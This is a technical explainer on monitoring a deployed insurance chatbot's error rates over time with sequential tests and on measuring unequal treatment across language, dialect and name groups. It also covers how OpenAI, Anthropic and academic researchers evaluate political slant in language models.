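n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 4% to 6% requires about 1,860 answers in each period. With 1,000 answers a month, the insurer would detect it only about half the time, so finding "no significant change" would be weak evidence that the error rate had not changed. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% would require about 6,700 answers per period, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

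A CUSUM chart can detect small, lasting increases sooner than an ordinary control chart. It adds up each week's excess over the baseline, so several slightly bad weeks together can raise an alarm. The total resets to zero when it goes negative.

### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single planned test. If staff run 12 independent monthly tests and the assistant never changes, they have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during the year (1 − 0.95^12). Rechecking the accumulated results every day also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports a simulation of six equally good models. When the data were checked 200 times, standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly ranked some model above another in 30% to 51% of runs. With a single planned check, their error rates were below 4%.

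One remedy is to use an anytime-valid test, which keeps its stated error rate however often people check the results. In that simulation, such a test was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

A simple test of this kind keeps a score that starts at 1. Each faulty answer multiplies the score by 0.06 ÷ 0.04 = 1.5, and each sound answer multiplies it by 0.94 ÷ 0.96 = 0.979. Each multiplier is the probability of that verdict at an error rate of 6% divided by its probability at 4%. If the rate is 4%, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 1.5 + 0.96 × 0.979 = 1, so the score neither rises nor falls on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20.

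The staff can update the score after every answer and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. If 10 of the first 100 answers are faulty, the score is 8.7, which is suspicious but too low for an alarm. If the true error rate is 6%, the alarm would come after about 700 answers on average.

This example treats the 4% baseline as known. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a more general test that allows for uncertainty about it:

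1. Calculate an upper bound on the baseline error rate from an initial labelled sample.
2. Choose a tolerance, which is the largest increase that doesn't require action.
3. As new labels arrive, keep updating a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level, even if the traffic keeps changing. Podkopaev and Ramdas want alarms only for harmful changes. A test for any change in the traffic would alert the insurer too often. With 200,000 questions a month, a rise in the share of coverage questions from 10.0% to 10.3% is statistically significant but would raise the error rate by less than 0.03 percentage points.

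The weakness of this procedure is that the average in step 3 responds slowly to a change. Suppose the insurer has monitored a steady 4% for a year and tolerates an increase of one point. If the rate then jumps to 8%, the average since monitoring began won't pass 5% for four months, even if the insurer knows each month's rate exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that one way around this is to start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The staff would then have to accept an occasional false alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), on monthly monitoring of loan-risk models, gives an idea of how often. Under its assumptions, one of its rules at the 5% level goes at least 20 months on average before a false alarm.

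*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of test with PPI. In each period, a grader or other model labels a large batch of cases, and a small batch of true labels is used to correct that model's bias. The guarantee against false alarms holds however bad the grader is, and a good grader should make real alarms come earlier.

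### Late and missing labels

The hardest labels to get are often the most trustworthy. For example, an insurer may not learn that its assistant gave a customer the wrong deadline until it rejects the customer's claim months later.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found plans for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates.

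Tests for changes in the data are separate from tests for worse performance. Staff can test for covariate shift, a change in the inputs, without labels. The insurer could, for example, compare the topics, languages and lengths of this month's questions with those of a baseline month. Concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same input, and detecting it requires labels. If the insurer shortens the deadline for reporting storm damage from 60 days to 45, the assistant may give the same answer to the same question, but that answer is now wrong.

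Dolin and colleagues distinguish performance that has dropped by more than a set amount since the baseline from performance that is below a fixed minimum. An insurer that tests only for a drop could keep using an assistant that performed poorly from the start.

When true labels are scarce, Dolin and colleagues suggest surrogates, such as 30-day hospital readmission in place of 90-day outcomes, but warn that surrogates can be noisy and get worse over time. The insurer could use reviewers' verdicts until it knows what happened to the claim, and its staff should compare old verdicts with the eventual outcomes to check for these problems. Dolin and colleagues also suggest using active learning to choose which cases people label, and cite versions that keep the test valid.

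Late labels can also create a false trend. If difficult answers wait two weeks for an adjudicator, the labeled answers from the newest weeks will be mostly easy ones, and the error rate will look too low. The staff should record each verdict under the date of the answer and mark a week's rate as provisional until nearly all its verdicts are in.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes raising alarms from estimated errors, without new labels. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods rely on assumptions that are hard to check and usually need many cases. Even a few dozen human verdicts a week would be a useful safeguard.

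Dolin and colleagues developed their framework for models that predict diagnoses and risks. They say it doesn't yet cover language models, whose varying outputs and hallucinations add further problems. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the challenges of monitoring.

### Finding the cause

The error rate can rise without the assistant getting worse if customers ask more questions about coverage, where errors are more common. The table compares a normal month with two others that share the same overall rate.

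| Month | Share of coverage questions | Errors, coverage | Errors, other | Overall rate | Rate reweighted to the normal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 12% | 3% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| After a hailstorm | 25% | 12% | 3% | 5.25% | 3.9% |
| After a model update | 10% | 12% | 4.5% | 5.25% | 5.25% |

To reweight the rate, staff multiply this month's error rate for each kind of question by that question's share in the normal month, then add the results. After the hailstorm, this gives 0.10 × 12% + 0.90 × 3% = 3.9%, so the change in the mix of questions explains the whole increase. Customers still got more wrong answers, so the insurer may want to improve its coverage answers before the next storm.

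Reweighting corrects only for differences that the staff have recorded. If the hailstorm made coverage questions harder as well as more common, the reweighted rate would rise even though the assistant hadn't changed. Finer categories help only if each contains enough reviewed answers.

To check the grader, the staff need a frozen reference set, an unchanging collection of old questions, answers and documents with human verdicts. They can use the calibration set. Suppose the grader used to flag 12 of the set's 400 sound answers and now flags 28. Its specificity on the same material has dropped from 97% to 93%, so the grader has changed. This can happen without the insurer doing anything if the grader is also a rented model.

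The fixed questions that the insurer sends every night test the assistant instead. Because the questions stay the same, the staff can see which answers changed. If the score falls from 190 to 170 out of 200 because 25 answers went from right to wrong and 5 went from wrong to right, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000. The staff should first run the questions on several ordinary nights to see how many answers change anyway.

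Together these checks distinguish the main causes.

| Cause | Reweighted error rate | Grader's verdicts on stored answers | Score on the fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different mix of questions | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Changed grader | Rises if it relies on old calibration | Change | Steady if people mark the answers |
| Changed model, instructions, filters or retrieval | Rises | Steady | Falls |
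| Changed policy terms | Rises | Steady | Falls once experts update the agreed answers |

If the score on the fixed questions falls, the insurer's staff can first check their own log of changes. If the log shows nothing for that date, they can send the model some complete old prompts, with the instructions and retrieved passages unchanged. Worse answers than before suggest an unannounced model update. If the answers are as good as before, the fault is more likely in the retrieval software or a filter.

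Several causes can occur at once, and a model update can also make an unchanged grader less accurate. Detecting that loss of accuracy requires human verdicts on the new model's answers, because the answers in the frozen reference set came from the old model.

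## Measuring unequal treatment of groups

To find out whether Spanish-speaking customers get wrong answers more often than other customers, the insurer has to compare groups. It could compare the quality of the answers each group receives, the replies different people get to the same question, the amount of insulting content, or the decisions that follow from the conversations. These comparisons can give opposite results for the same assistant.

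### Four indicators

A service gap is a difference between groups in the quality of the answers they get:

service gap = rate in one group − rate in another group

The rate can be the share of answers with an error, the share of questions the assistant declines, or the share of conversations that solve the customer's problem. If the assistant declines 4% of English questions and 9% of Spanish ones, the gap in refusals is 5 percentage points. The insurer should look at several rates together, because an assistant that declines most of the hard Spanish questions will have a low Spanish error rate. What counts as good service also depends on the product. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) points out that refusing a direct question is a fault in a customer service assistant but may be what a tutoring assistant should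 do.

A counterfactual pair consists of two prompts that differ only in a cue to a person's group, such as a name:

net difference = (pairs where group A gets the worse answer − pairs where group B does) ÷ all pairs

Suppose the insurer asks 1,000 questions twice, once as María and once as Mary. Reviewers who can't see the names judge María's answer worse in 40 pairs and Mary's worse in 25. A model's answers vary even when the same person asks twice, so the insurer subtracts the second count from the first. The net difference is 1.5% of pairs, with a 95% interval from about −0.1% to 3.1%, so it could be due to chance.

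The prevalence of stereotyping or demeaning content is the share of checked answers that contain it. If reviewers find 4 condescending replies among 1,000 answers to Spanish-speaking customers, the prevalence is 0.4%, with an interval of about 0.1% to 1.0%. The insurer needs this figure as well as the gaps between groups, because an assistant that demeaned all groups equally would have no gap.

An allocation gap is a difference in a decision or benefit that the assistant influences. Suppose the assistant helps decide which claims go to fast handling, and it sends 60% of English-language claims there but only 45% of Spanish-language ones. There are three common ways to judge such a gap:

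- Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in every group. Here the rates differ by 15 points.
- The four-fifths rule requires the lowest selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest. Here the ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, which fails.
- Equalised odds requires the same selection rate among suitable cases in each group, and the same rate among unsuitable cases.

The table shows how the assistant could fail the first two tests and pass the third.

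| Out of 100 claims in each language | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for fast handling | 60 | 40 |
| Suitable and sent there | 54 (90%) | 36 (90%) |
| Unsuitable but sent there | 6 of 40 (15%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Total sent there | 60 | 45 |

To reach demographic parity without dropping any suitable claims, the insurer would have to send 24 of the 60 unsuitable Spanish-language claims (40%) to fast handling, compared with 15% of the unsuitable English-language claims. When groups differ in their share of suitable cases, a system can meet both standards only if it selects suitable and unsuitable cases equally often, which would make it useless.

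Equalised odds is the better test if the insurer trusts its own judgement of which claims are suitable. But fewer Spanish claims may be suitable because the assistant gave poor instructions in Spanish about which photographs to attach. Equalised odds would miss this problem, but the difference in selection rates would show it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that unequal service can lead to unequal allocation in this way.

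The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 US hiring guidelines and is only a rule of thumb. Its result also depends on which outcome people count. If the insurer pays 98% of claims in one group and 94% in another, the ratio is 0.96, well above the 0.8 threshold, yet the second group's claims are rejected three times as often. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against enforcing fixed outcomes such as an 80% ratio on general-purpose AI, because researchers understand too little about how a developer's choices affect fairness later. It asks deployers to disclose how they personalise answers and to evaluate fairness rigorously. Its objection to fixed outcomes is weaker for a single, well-defined decision such as fast handling.

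| Indicator | Use it when | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Service gap | Staff can sort live answers by group | Whether the group or the mix of questions explains the gap |
| Counterfactual pairs | Staff want to know if a cue alone changes the answer | Differences in how people write and what they ask |
| Stereotyping or demeaning content | The assistant writes freely to or about people | Polite answers that are wrong |
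| Allocation gap | The assistant influences a decision | Bad answers that never lead to a decision |

If an insurer's assistant ignored names, a test that changed only the customer's name from María to Mary would show no difference. Spanish-speaking customers could still get twice as many wrong answers as English speakers because the insurer never translated its policy documents.

### Real and false service gaps

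Suppose reviewers mark 1,000 English answers and find 35 faulty, then mark 500 Spanish answers and find 30 faulty. The rates are 3.5% and 6.0%, and the gap is 2.5 points. Its 95% interval is

gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

which gives 2.5 ± 2.4, or about 0.1 to 4.9 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be trivial or it could be larger than the whole English error rate. A simple random sample of 1,500 answers would have included only about 225 Spanish ones. The margin would then have been 3.3 points and the interval would have included zero, so staff who care about this gap should sample each language separately.

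They should also be careful about how many groups they compare, because each extra comparison, like each extra monthly test, raises the chance of a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. The Spanish gap would not be significant after this correction, even with only two comparisons.

A real gap in error rates between groups may arise because the groups ask different kinds of questions. At this insurer, 12% of answers about coverage are faulty, compared with 3% of all others. If a third of the Spanish questions were about coverage but only 5.6% of the English ones, the error rates would be 6.0% and 3.5%, even though the assistant handled each kind of question equally well in both languages. Reweighting both groups to the same mix of questions would make the gap disappear, and the insurer would know to improve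 the assistant's answers about coverage rather than its handling of Spanish.

An automated grader can show a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose the true error rate is 3.9% in both English and Spanish, and the grader catches 80% of faulty answers in both. If it also wrongly flags 3% of correct answers in English but 6% in Spanish, the measured error rate will be higher in Spanish. The grader might, for instance, mistake correct Spanish paraphrases of an English policy for unsupported claims.

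| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Faulty answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Sound answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Total flagged | 6.0% | 8.9% |

Grading more answers makes the false gap between English and Spanish look more certain without removing it. If the grader marks the whole month's traffic, the gap is still 2.9 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3. Using the grader's English sensitivity and specificity to correct the results for both languages widens the gap, because the Spanish estimate becomes 7.6%. Using each language's own sensitivity and specificity gives 3.9% for both.

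The grader could also hide a real gap. Suppose its specificity were 97% in both languages and the true error rates were 3.5% in English and 6.0% in Spanish. If it caught 80% of the faulty English answers but only 48% of the faulty Spanish ones, it would flag 5.7% of the answers in both languages.

There is some evidence that models judge groups' language unequally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites work by Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models, which score answers during a model's training, were about 4% less accurate on average on texts in African American Language. The insurer therefore needs human verdicts in each language. Calibration is expensive, because even with 400 sound answers marked in each language, the margin on the difference between the two specificities would be about 3 points, as large as the difference itself. It may be simpler to base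 the comparison on human verdicts alone.

### OpenAI's name-swapping study

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest published test with counterfactual pairs. First-person fairness means fairness to the person using the chatbot, as opposed to the people a system ranks or screens. Researchers have long used names to test for discrimination. In a 2004 experiment, fictitious job applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

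ChatGPT can learn a user's name through its memory feature or through custom instructions, which the user writes, and at the time it had the name in about 15% of chats. The OpenAI researchers used 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had written up to January 2024. They proceeded as follows:

1. A model sorted real prompts into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or a cover letter. About 30% of prompts fitted one of the tasks, and the researchers also drew a random sample of all prompts.
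2. They kept only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.
3. Each of six models answered the message as if the user had a certain name, using two random names from each group.
4. GPT-4o, as the grader, compared pairs of answers. It had to decide whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so which way round.
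5. The researchers subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes in the expected direction.

The subtraction removes chance differences. For example, a request for project ideas for "ECE" could produce ideas for early childhood education or for an engineering subject. If the model produces each half the time regardless of the user's name, a quarter of the pairs will have education ideas for the woman and engineering ideas for the man. Another quarter will have the opposite, so the net rate is zero.

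The researchers did not tell the grader which group had received which answer. In an earlier version they did, and the grader classified nearly every difference as a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the group labels, it often classified the new pairing as harmful too. Any organisation that uses a grader to look for bias should expect the same problem.

Across random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest in open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the five newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, except in restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Gender stereotypes were most common for white-sounding names and least common for Asian-sounding ones.

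The researchers also tested whether answer quality differed by gender or race. GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference between groups. This finding is the closest to the insurer's main worry, but a grader without the policy documents would miss many of the insurer's errors.

Results also depend on where the name appears. For GPT-4o mini, stereotypes were about twice as common when the name was in its memory as when it was in the custom instructions. The insurer should therefore put test names wherever its assistant normally reads them, such as the customer's account record.

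To check the grader, the researchers paid a diverse group of people to judge pairs of answers to public prompts. They used 50 pairs for the gender test and recruited equal numbers of raters from the two groups for each racial comparison.

| Comparison | Correlation between grader and people | Agreement on the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
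| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The gender results are therefore fairly reliable, but the Hispanic results are weak. Graders from other companies were not substantially better overall, although the largest Llama model reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison. The measured rates of racial stereotyping may be low partly because the grader misses stereotypes that people notice.

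Eloundou and colleagues also had the grader search for harmless-looking differences. The grader rated the answer to the female name as using simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. They call these results a proof of concept because the grader's judgements of simple language correlated with people's at only 0.48.

People in different groups also write differently and ask about different things, and swapping names misses both of these likely sources of unequal service. The study covered only English text, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* adds that not all users share their names and that other information about them probably matters.

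OpenAI still uses a version of the gender test on its current models. The test now has more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o mini was often biased, and the user gives a name at the start of the conversation. Because the prompts are about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, OpenAI divides the result by ten. It reports scores of 1.3% for GPT-5.1, 1.0% for GPT-5.2, 0.9% for GPT-5.4 and 1.1% for GPT-5.5. It says GPT-5.5 is on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence interval of the other two. Even after scaling, these scores are roughly ten times the 2024 rate for random chats. Newer models may stereotype more, but it seems more likely that dividing by ten doesn't recover the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the grader in its tests of GPT-5.6, which makes scores easier to compare over time but keeps the grader's weaknesses.

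### Dialect, language and personal traits

Customers rarely tell an insurer's assistant their race or education, but they write every message in some dialect. Harvey and colleagues tested whether dialect affects the answers given by Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They used a rule-based tool to rewrite Amazon's published example questions in five English dialects, including African American, Indian and Appalachian English. They then removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors in stages, which gave 720 prompts. Rufus gave worse answers to the dialect prompts, and typing errors widened the gap. For example, it gave care instructions when asked in standard English whether a jacket was machine washable, but linked to other jackets when asked "this here jacket machine washable?"

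The insurer could copy this procedure, since it requires only the ability to send questions. Writing prompts that differ only in dialect is harder. Harvey and colleagues examined a dataset, used in earlier research, that pairs tweets in African American English with standard English versions. The people who wrote the standard versions had made them more formal, and over 10% of the originals contained more swear words than their pairs. A model might answer such tweets differently because of the swearing. Harvey and colleagues also advise against having language models write the dialect, because models exaggerate it. Ideally, speakers of the dialect would write the questions.

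*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested three models on questions they had answered correctly in standard English and found lower accuracy in every non-standard variety of English. This selection set the standard English score at 100%, so the other scores could not be higher. Some of the drop would probably appear if researchers asked the same questions in standard English again, so the insurer should include such a repeat in its own tests.

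Haq and Saldías compared the effects of dialect and stated identity on two small open models, using 2,219 unfinished Wikipedia sentences on sensitive topics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Qwen never refused. Gemma 3 12B's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white.

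Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity triggers safety filters and that dialect bypasses them, but their counts suggest a more ordinary explanation. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which look more like confusion over an unfinished sentence than the work of a safety filter. The model evaded 630 prompts from users who said they were Black. When users stated no identity, it evaded 116 prompts in African American English and 95 in standard English. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from leaving out the identity, and African American English drew slightly more evasions than standard English. The difference between stated identities is still troubling, and a search for outright refusals would have missed nearly all of it.

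Haq and Saldías also describe earlier work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B made more mistakes and refused more often when a short biography described the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. Newer models do better on one measure, how often answers leave out information the user needs for a decision. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this by placing similar facts in an assistant's stored memory. The largest effect was on Gemini, which omitted such information 8 points more often for users with English as a second language, with an interval of 1 to 15 points. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero.

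Stored preferences had a much larger effect, raising Gemini's omission rate from 16% to 64%. If customers who struggle with written English ask for short answers more often, they could miss more of the facts they need, even though the assistant treats everyone with that preference alike.

The gap between languages is largest where training text is scarce. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites higher error rates in Swahili and Burmese, and a large drop in performance from questions about American culture to questions about Ethiopian culture asked in Amharic. Spanish has far more training text, so a large gap at the insurer would more likely come from its documents, retrieval software or grader.

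### When group membership is unknown

The insurer can detect the language of a message, but it probably doesn't know a customer's ethnicity, education or disabilities. Asking customers is the most accurate way to find out, but only some will reply, and people who gave up after a bad answer from the assistant are unlikely to be among them. The law may also limit what the insurer can ask and keep. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, data on ethnic origin or health are special categories that an organisation may process only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent. If the insurer collects such data, claims handlers shouldn't be able to see them.

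Staff could instead infer ethnicity from names, perhaps combined with addresses. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that names can't reliably identify a person's group. Such mistakes usually make a gap look smaller:

observed gap = true gap × (a − b)

where a is the share of people labelled as members of the group who really belong to it, and b is the share of people labelled as non-members who belong to it. If a is 80% and b is 5%, a true gap of 2.5 points will appear as 1.9. The formula assumes that labelling mistakes have nothing to do with service quality, which is doubtful. Hispanic customers with English surnames may be more likely to write in English, for example, and so get the better answers. Inference doesn't avoid the legal problem either, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which reveal a sensitive trait indirectly have the same protection.

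Language is the easiest stand-in for ethnicity because the insurer already knows the language of every message. But it measures the treatment of people who write in Spanish, not of Hispanic customers, many of whom write in English. Some bilingual customers may also switch to English after a poor Spanish answer. The insurer would then count their later questions as English, and the Spanish figures would leave out people whom the Spanish service had failed. Using language instead of ethnicity may not remove the legal risk, because in some places unequal treatment by language can amount to discrimination by national origin.

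Counterfactual pairs avoid these problems because staff invent the customers. Another option is to recruit volunteers who describe themselves and then use the assistant through their own accounts. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) used this approach with ChatGPT. Participants checked whether it had their name and then pasted in 13 set questions, so the answers could reflect whatever it had stored about them, an effect that tests from a blank account can't detect.

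### Whether bias benchmarks predict bias in use

Developers often test for bias with fixed sets of questions such as BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (2022). A typical item describes two people from different groups and asks, for example, which one uses drugs. Some items include the answer in the text, while for others the only correct reply is that there isn't enough information to tell.

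A good BBQ score is weak evidence that an assistant treats groups fairly in service. BBQ's questions name the groups openly and are about third parties, whereas the insurer's customers ask about their own policies and reveal their group, if at all, through their language. Haq and Saldías cite a 2024 study by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 showed little or no bias on such benchmarks but clear bias on subtler tests of association, most of all for race. They also cite Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models described African Americans favourably when the text named their race but judged writers of African American English harshly.

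The subtler tests may not predict behaviour well either. Eloundou and colleagues cite research by Morehouse and colleagues in which GPT-4 associated jobs with genders, but these associations had little effect on how it evaluated cover letters. All these studies tested models that developers have since replaced. None compared benchmark scores with service gaps across deployed assistants, which would settle whether the tests predict behaviour.

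BBQ is still useful as a quick check for problems. If a new model version scores much worse than the old one, the insurer should find out why before switching. But a model can do well on the unanswerable items by always declining to judge. Eloundou and colleagues similarly note that "the chatbot which never responds has zero name bias".

### Which differences count as harm

People who agree on all the figures can still disagree about whether anyone has been harmed, because they may use different baselines. Suppose 6.0% of the assistant's Spanish answers and 3.5% of its English ones are faulty, and that before the insurer had an assistant, Spanish-speaking customers waited two days for an agent who was wrong 8% of the time. Spanish-speaking customers are now worse off than English-speaking ones but better off than they were without AI, which is the baseline in NIST's examples. The comparison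 with English-speaking customers matters for deciding what to improve, and the comparison with service before AI matters for deciding whether to keep the Spanish service.

Eloundou and colleagues present both sides of the dispute over whether answers to counterfactual pairs should differ at all. A chatbot arguably shouldn't treat people differently because of their names, since a name is poor evidence of who someone is. But some personalisation may serve users better on average. For example, a girl who asks for a story may like a heroine. The question is easier for the insurer, because the deadline for reporting storm damage never depends on the customer's name.

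Sometimes it isn't clear which group got the better answer. Haq and Saldías measured how negative each answer was compared with the original Wikipedia text. When asked about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., the models referred vaguely to "legal trouble" if the user said they were Black or Singaporean, but mentioned his conviction if the instruction was in dialect. Haq and Saldías treat the blunter answers as a loss of protection, but a reader who wanted the facts could reasonably consider them better.

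Another weakness of any standard based only on the gap is that the insurer could meet it by making its English answers worse, so it should publish each group's error rate alongside the gap. Harvey and colleagues suggest that an organisation with a minimum quality standard apply the same minimum to every dialect, which rules out closing the gap that way.

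## Measuring political slant

Political slant is a systematic tendency for an assistant's answers to favour one party, group or ideology. Comparing answers across groups of customers can miss slant, because an assistant could give every customer the same one-sided answer. Researchers therefore have to examine the content of answers to contested questions.

Political questions often have no agreed correct answer. If a customer asks the insurer's assistant how long she has to report storm damage, a reviewer can check the answer against her policy, but no document can settle whether the state should cap insurance premiums. Researchers therefore compare the answer with a written standard of objectivity or with the model's answer to the opposite request, or they ask readers from different parties to judge it.

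### Scoring answers against a written standard

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that the company built as follows:

1. Staff assembled about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics from US party platforms and cultural disputes. The five ranged from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one.
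2. They wrote reference answers to illustrate OpenAI's published rules on objectivity.
3. They studied the models' answers and identified five forms of bias.
4. GPT-5 thinking, as the automated grader, scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased).

The five forms are:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting her words in scare quotes
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
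- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully where several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for only one
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias appeared mainly in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal questions had more effect than charged conservative ones. Even the reference answers scored above zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute measurements.

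OpenAI tested mainly US English and left out answers that depend on web search. An assistant that retrieves documents can also be slanted in its choice of sources, which this test would not detect.

### Comparing answers to opposite requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that differ in the political position they take. For the insurer, one prompt might ask for an essay in favour of capping premiums and the other for an essay against it. These pairs resemble counterfactual pairs, which differ instead in a cue to the user's group.

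Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The main measure was even-handedness, meaning that the model helps with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also recorded refusals and whether each answer acknowledged opposing views.

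| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. The last column matters because system prompts can noticeably change the result, and Claude was given one with instructions to be even-handed. GPT-5 might have done better with similar instructions, though Gemini ranked first without any.

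By September 2026, Anthropic's scores were close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The number of failed pairs fell from about 69 to about 23. Most of the improvement came from humorous stories and requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

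Mythos 5.1 failed so few pairs that the grader's mistakes could matter as much as the model's. In the 2025 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 disagreed about even-handedness on 8% of the pairs they both graded, nearly five times Mythos 5.1's failure rate.

The two companies' tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. A model that argues passionately for whichever side the user is on could get full marks on Anthropic's even-handedness test, but OpenAI's grader would penalise it for amplifying the user's slant.

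### Asking readers, and other yardsticks

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked Americans to judge the slant of 24 models by showing them pairs of answers to questions on 30 political topics, without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, and they rated Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

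The agreement between parties is the strongest part of this evidence. If people called any answer they disliked slanted, Democrats would have seen the models as neutral or right-leaning. But a correct answer can seem slanted to readers who believe something false, so perceived slant isn't the same as inaccuracy. The researchers chose mostly questions about values, which facts alone can't settle, to reduce this problem.

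They also found that a simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans. A deployer can add such an instruction without the developer's help.

Many older studies gave models a political questionnaire. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) shows that the results are fragile. It ran the Political Compass Test on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. The test places people on a left-right and a libertarian-authoritarian scale. Most models came out as left-wing and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the results considerably. A study that used only one combination could have reported a position that came largely from its own wording.

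*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares how models say they would vote on real parliamentary motions with how parties actually voted. Placing models and parties on the same map shows which parties a model resembles, but not which position is neutral. A model's vote on a motion may also be a poor guide to how it explains the issue to a user.

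### How to read OpenAI's estimate for live traffic

OpenAI also applied its grading method to a representative sample of ChatGPT traffic. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. This sounds hard to reconcile with the readers' verdict, but the readers judged only answers to political questions, while OpenAI's denominator also includes answers about recipes and spreadsheets. If only political questions get slanted answers, then

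slanted share of all answers = political share of questions × slanted share of political answers

The table shows how much slant an overall rate of 0.01% would allow.

| Political questions, as a share of traffic | Slanted answers, as a share of political answers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.02% | 50% |

OpenAI says the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare and partly because the model is robust, but it doesn't publish the share of political questions. Readers therefore can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

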